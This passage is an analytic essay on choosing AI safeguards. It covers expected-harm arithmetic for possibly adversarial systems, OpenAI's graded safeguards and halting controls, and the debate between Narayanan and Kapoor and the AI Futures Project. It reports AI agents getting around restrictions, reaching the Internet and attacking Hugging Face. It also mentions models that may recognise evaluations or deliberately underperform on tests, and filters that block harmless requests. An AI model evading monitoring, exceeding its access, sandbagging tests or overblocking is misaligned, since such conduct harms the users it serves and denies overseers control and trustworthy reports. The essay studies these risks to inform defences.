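| Dependent | One works only if the other holds | An alarm for runaway programs is useless if the agent can edit the alarm's settings |
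| Independent | Neither affects the other | Encrypting customers' addresses doesn't affect errors in their invoices |

Under the monotonicity assumption, every pair is reinforcing. Conflicting pairs are the obvious exceptions, but independent pairs may cause more trouble, because nothing goes visibly wrong when a company neglects one side. A company that encrypts its records and isolates its servers can easily believe it has dealt with AI risk, even though nobody checks the invoices.

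Dependent pairs give people who worry only about accidents a reason to care about attackers too. In 2017, attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and planted malware in its emergency shutdown controllers. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which exposed the attack. If the malware had worked, the plant might have had no protection against an ordinary leak or overheating. Similarly, developers need to protect an agent's monitoring from the agent, even if they trust the agent.

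A redesign can remove a conflict. For example, an inside handle on an electrically locked door lets people leave while the door stays locked from the outside. It is therefore worth looking for a redesign before calculating which side to favor.

### The break-even probability

When no redesign is available, the choice depends on how likely the system is to be adversarial. In the earlier invented table, safeguard A, under which a person approves every action, allowed harm of 10 with an adversarial system and 4 with an ordinary one. Safeguard B, which relied on backups, allowed 100 and 1. If p is the probability that the system is adversarial, the expected harm is

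- 10p + 4(1 − p) under A
- 100p + 1(1 − p) under B.

A is better when 90p is greater than 3(1 − p), which means when p is above 3/93, or about 3%.

Counting the accidents A caused raised its harm with an ordinary system from 4 to 12. A is then better only when 90p is greater than 11(1 − p), which means p must be above 11/101, or about 11%. A company that put p at 5% and forgot to count those accidents would wrongly choose A.

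In general, if A prevents b units of harm with an adversarial system and adds c units with an ordinary one, the break-even probability is c/(b + c). This probability depends heavily on the system's capability. If the system is too weak to do much damage even when it tries, b might be 9 instead of 90, and with c = 11 the break-even probability rises to 55%. If it could do ten times as much damage as in the table, b is 900 and the probability falls to 1.2%. The same burdensome safeguard can therefore be a mistake for one model but worthwhile for a more capable successor, even if nobody thinks the successor is more likely to be adversarial.

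A safeguard that does fairly well in both cases makes the estimate of p less important. Suppose that under safeguard C, the company keeps its backups out of the agent's reach and requires approval only before actions that nobody can undo. Suppose also that C allows harm of 15 with an adversarial system and 1.5 with an ordinary one. C is then better than B when p is above about 0.6%, and better than A, with A's accidents included, when p is below about 68%. Many companies could say that p is within that range, even though few could say whether it is 3% or 11%.

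The company could also test its system before choosing. Suppose p is 5%, so that B is better than A, with an expected harm of 5.95. The test catches half of all adversarial systems and wrongly flags a tenth of ordinary ones, and the company uses A if its system is flagged and B if it isn't. The expected harm falls to about 4.7. But if adversarial systems hide so well that the test flags them no more often than ordinary ones, the expected harm is about 6.5, which is worse than using B without testing. This is a real concern, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

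### When the calculation breaks down

Many people doubt that anyone can estimate p. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. They say catastrophic AI risk has neither, and that forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude.

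The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress in AI, disagrees. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that Narayanan and Kapoor treat the probability of nuclear war as something people can estimate, even though forecasters disagree about that too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. The group also warns against treating an uncertain danger as if it were certainly absent, as many people did with COVID-19 in early 2020.

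Each side has a point about a different kind of system. A company that has run a coding agent a million times can count from its records how often the agent tried to get around a restriction. Nobody has such records for superintelligence. Even the company's records would be a poor guide if the next job gave the agent a new reason to cheat, as impossible tasks did at OpenAI.

A rule that doesn't mention probabilities may still assume one. For example, the company could choose the safeguard it would regret least. It would compare what it would lose with A if the system turned out to be ordinary (11) and with B if it turned out to be adversarial (90), and choose A because that loss is smaller. With two safeguards and two kinds of system, this rule always gives the same answer as assuming that p is 50%. Someone who thinks 50% is absurdly high for a spreadsheet assistant has a good reason to reject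 the rule for that assistant.

Irreversible harm raises a different problem, because comparing averages works only if savings in one case can make up for losses in another. Suppose a company runs 30 unrelated systems, each with a 2% chance of being adversarial. B has the lower expected harm for each system, but there is a 45% chance that at least one is adversarial. If a loss of 100 would bankrupt the company, savings on the other systems can't make up for it. Anthropic's report assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. With that distinction, a company can accept B where it could recover from the harm and insist on A where it couldn't.

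Very large harms can also determine the result even when p is tiny. If the 100 in the table were a million, A would be better whenever p was above about 0.001%, and no test could show that p was lower than that. With an infinite harm, any probability above zero would justify any finite burden. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such calculations tend to lead to absurd conclusions. But the same difficulty can arise with finite harms, and skipping the calculation doesn't make the harm smaller. In such cases, a developer may do better to ask whether it can keep the system away from the irreversible action altogether.

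Finally, the table doesn't account for changes in a system over time. A model may be too weak to get around its sandbox this year, but its successor may be able to, and the company might not notice the difference until it has given the successor the same access.

### Safeguards that tighten with capability

Many developers respond to this with *graded safeguards*, which become stricter when a model reaches a capability level set in advance. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that developers set risk thresholds, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if those safeguards aren't in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' policies include such commitments.

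OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field, OpenAI promises to reduce the risk sufficiently before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

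In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a second kind of grading. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage of use, and each stage relies on different protection. The table is based on the account in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
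| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work, outside isolation | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Wide release to people and organizations | Alignment, filters and later investigation |

Isolation is strictest at the start, when OpenAI knows least about a new model, and loosens as evidence accumulates. This is sensible if the main uncertainty is whether the model is adversarial. OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it treats a new model as a possible adversary until tests suggest otherwise. Once employees start using the model, it can reach the Internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in the risk. Before allowing this access, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and replays records of real coding work to see how the model behaves. Employees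 who use the model for coding normally also have to use an automatic reviewer that sends risky actions back to them.

OpenAI's control system can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts through the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The models also stop if the control system fails. OpenAI chose this design, accepting that an ordinary fault could interrupt research.

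The time it takes to halt a job is only part of the delay. When the agent reached the outside chatbot in September, monitoring detected it within 15 minutes, a person started to investigate three minutes later, and the job ended after two and a half hours. Cutting the last step to 35 seconds would have saved most of that time, but the agent would still have had up to 18 minutes before that step began. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the Internet.

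### Grading too late

Graded safeguards depend on the developer recognizing a dangerous capability before it causes harm. OpenAI didn't manage this in July. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was not in the Critical category, since Astra was the first model to enter it. OpenAI had no plan to release the research model, so deployment rules didn't protect anyone from it either.

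The attack also happened while OpenAI was measuring how dangerous its models were. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities. Reducing safeguards makes sense because testers can learn little about how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But if the test shows that a model needs better isolation, the model already needed it during the test. A developer has to choose the test's safeguards before it sees the result, so it should choose them for the most capable model it might plausibly have.

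The same argument applies between tests. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months and a company tests for it every six. By the next test, a model could be 2.8 times as capable as at the last one, so the company should tighten its safeguards when the ability reaches about a third of the dangerous level. This margin works only if growth is steady. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists possible sudden changes with scale as another limitation. The margin would also fail if a model deliberately did badly on a test.

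Since July, OpenAI has moved some of its safeguards earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger monitoring and security on 18 August, when the company had only preliminary evidence about Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, saying that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, the structured arguments that aviation and nuclear power use.

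Tightening early can also block harmless requests, as Claude Fable 5's biology filters did. A developer can reduce this harm with a procedure for loosening a safeguard when the evidence improves. Thresholds that only tighten would eventually apply the strictest rules to every capable model, including those doing harmless work.

### Restricting AI or preparing for it

Governments face the same choice on a larger scale, with less opportunity to fit the safeguard to the system. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a "normal" technology like electricity or the Internet, with large effects that spread over decades while people stay in control. They argue that defences against superintelligence can worsen the risks of such a technology.

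They mainly criticize *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Governments might require licences to build it, restrict chip exports, or ban companies from publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Having only a few developers makes them easier to watch, which helps if the danger is a superintelligence that escapes control. But if the danger is people misusing AI, or ordinary faults in it, nonproliferation concentrates power in a few companies and makes everyone depend on the same few models. Attackers could then exploit one flaw across thousands of products, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers would be able to study the models, and one leak of the weights could undo the policy.

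A safeguard that helps with weaker systems can be dangerous with a superintelligence. Publishing a model's weights spreads power and lets more people build defences, but it could also release a superintelligence that nobody can recall.

An invented example shows why both claims can be true. Suppose each developer's model has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chances are independent. If everyone uses one model, there is a 5% chance that everyone is exposed at once. If ten models share the market equally, the chance that everyone is exposed at once is practically zero, but the chance that at least one model has the flaw is 40%. If the flaw lets criminals steal data, ten models are much safer, because most people can carry on and help the rest. If the flaw makes a model escape human control, and one such model is enough for a catastrophe, then a catastrophe is eight times as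 likely with ten models. In practice, models that share training data also share flaws, so both the benefit and the danger of having ten would be somewhat smaller.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that splitting the difference would help. They recommend *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm, and they sort the possible measures into four classes:

| Class | Examples |
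|---|---|
| Strengthening society generally | Protecting the free press and fair labor markets |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government |
| Direct measures that help whatever AI turns out to be | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, help for defenders who adopt AI |
| Measures that help if AI is normal but could make superintelligence harder to control | Publishing model weights, promoting competition, having several regulators |

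They call everything except the last class "no regret", and would pursue the last class cautiously while staying ready to change course. Their preferred technical defences work at the point where harm would happen. An email filter can block a fraudulent message whether a criminal, a criminal's AI or a misaligned AI wrote it, and a company that makes DNA to order can refuse a dangerous sequence without knowing who designed it. Least privilege and backups are useful in both cases for the same reason.

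"No regret" is a little too strong. Every measure uses money and attention that could have gone elsewhere, so a measure can help in both cases and still be a poor choice. Some measures, such as encouraging hospitals to defend their computers with AI, also depend on the AI being reliable. The AI Futures Project points out that there is no defence if the attackers' and the defenders' systems are both misaligned.

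AI Futures Project's main objection is that these defences won't last. It accepts that control matters while AI is near human level, and thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's methods might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak. To explain why they would fail against superintelligence, it borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password protects against everyone except Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, which nothing can stop. Ordinary security assumes that people know who their friends are, that attackers have limited resources, and that the law will survive the attack. Spy agencies can't assume the first, so they also try to make sure their own staff are loyal. Similarly, AI Futures Project would rather avoid creating a hostile superintelligence than try to defend against one.

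This is a good argument that filters and passwords don't scale up, but the group doesn't present it as an argument against having them now, and it isn't one. The group also denies that most people worried about superintelligence want the policy that Narayanan and Kapoor attack. It expects the leading companies to reach dangerous capabilities well before anyone publishes comparable weights, so it would regulate those companies or seek international treaties, and leave open models largely alone. Such rules could limit both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control, which would remove much of the supposed conflict.

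In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, the two groups supported transparency, independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, avoid giving today's AI autonomous control of critical systems, and not rely on alignment as the only defence. They still disagreed about whether other forms of control would work once AI greatly exceeded human abilities.

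Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029, but by November 2026 OpenAI had used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay also held that AI's risks come mainly from its deployment rather than its development, and that a system that took orders too literally would fail in less important jobs before anyone trusted it with more important ones. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so before anyone had deployed them. These events weaken the case for concentrating on use and leaving development alone, though they don't establish that superintelligence is near.

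Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in 2026, in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers could justify extraordinary action by governments, including bans on releasing some models. They answer that government action becomes more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, the more it has these features:

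- it restricts people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated
- it falls on people who aren't directly responsible for the harm
- it bypasses the normal process of making laws.

They give the example of encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and wanted a way to read private messages, because it feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their communications. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The example supports their point that a restriction aimed at attackers can weaken everyone's defences. It is less useful as a guide to AI that might act on its own, because encryption software doesn't do that.

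Their practical objection doesn't depend on the analogy. Nuclear nonproliferation works as well as it does partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and according to the restatement, published models are only months behind the best private ones. If so, nonproliferation would delay the spread of AI capabilities by only months, and extending the delay would require increasingly harsh controls. The short gap is also a problem for the AI Futures Project's plan to regulate the leading companies and leave open models alone, because the open models would soon reach the level that had justified the rules.

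In their restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limiting access could help in the short run, and that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. Hospitals, schools and power grid operators would have to use that time to find and fix their weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this requires many agencies to cooperate and legislators to fund the work, which the US government has not been good at. They think this is one reason restricting a few companies looks so attractive.
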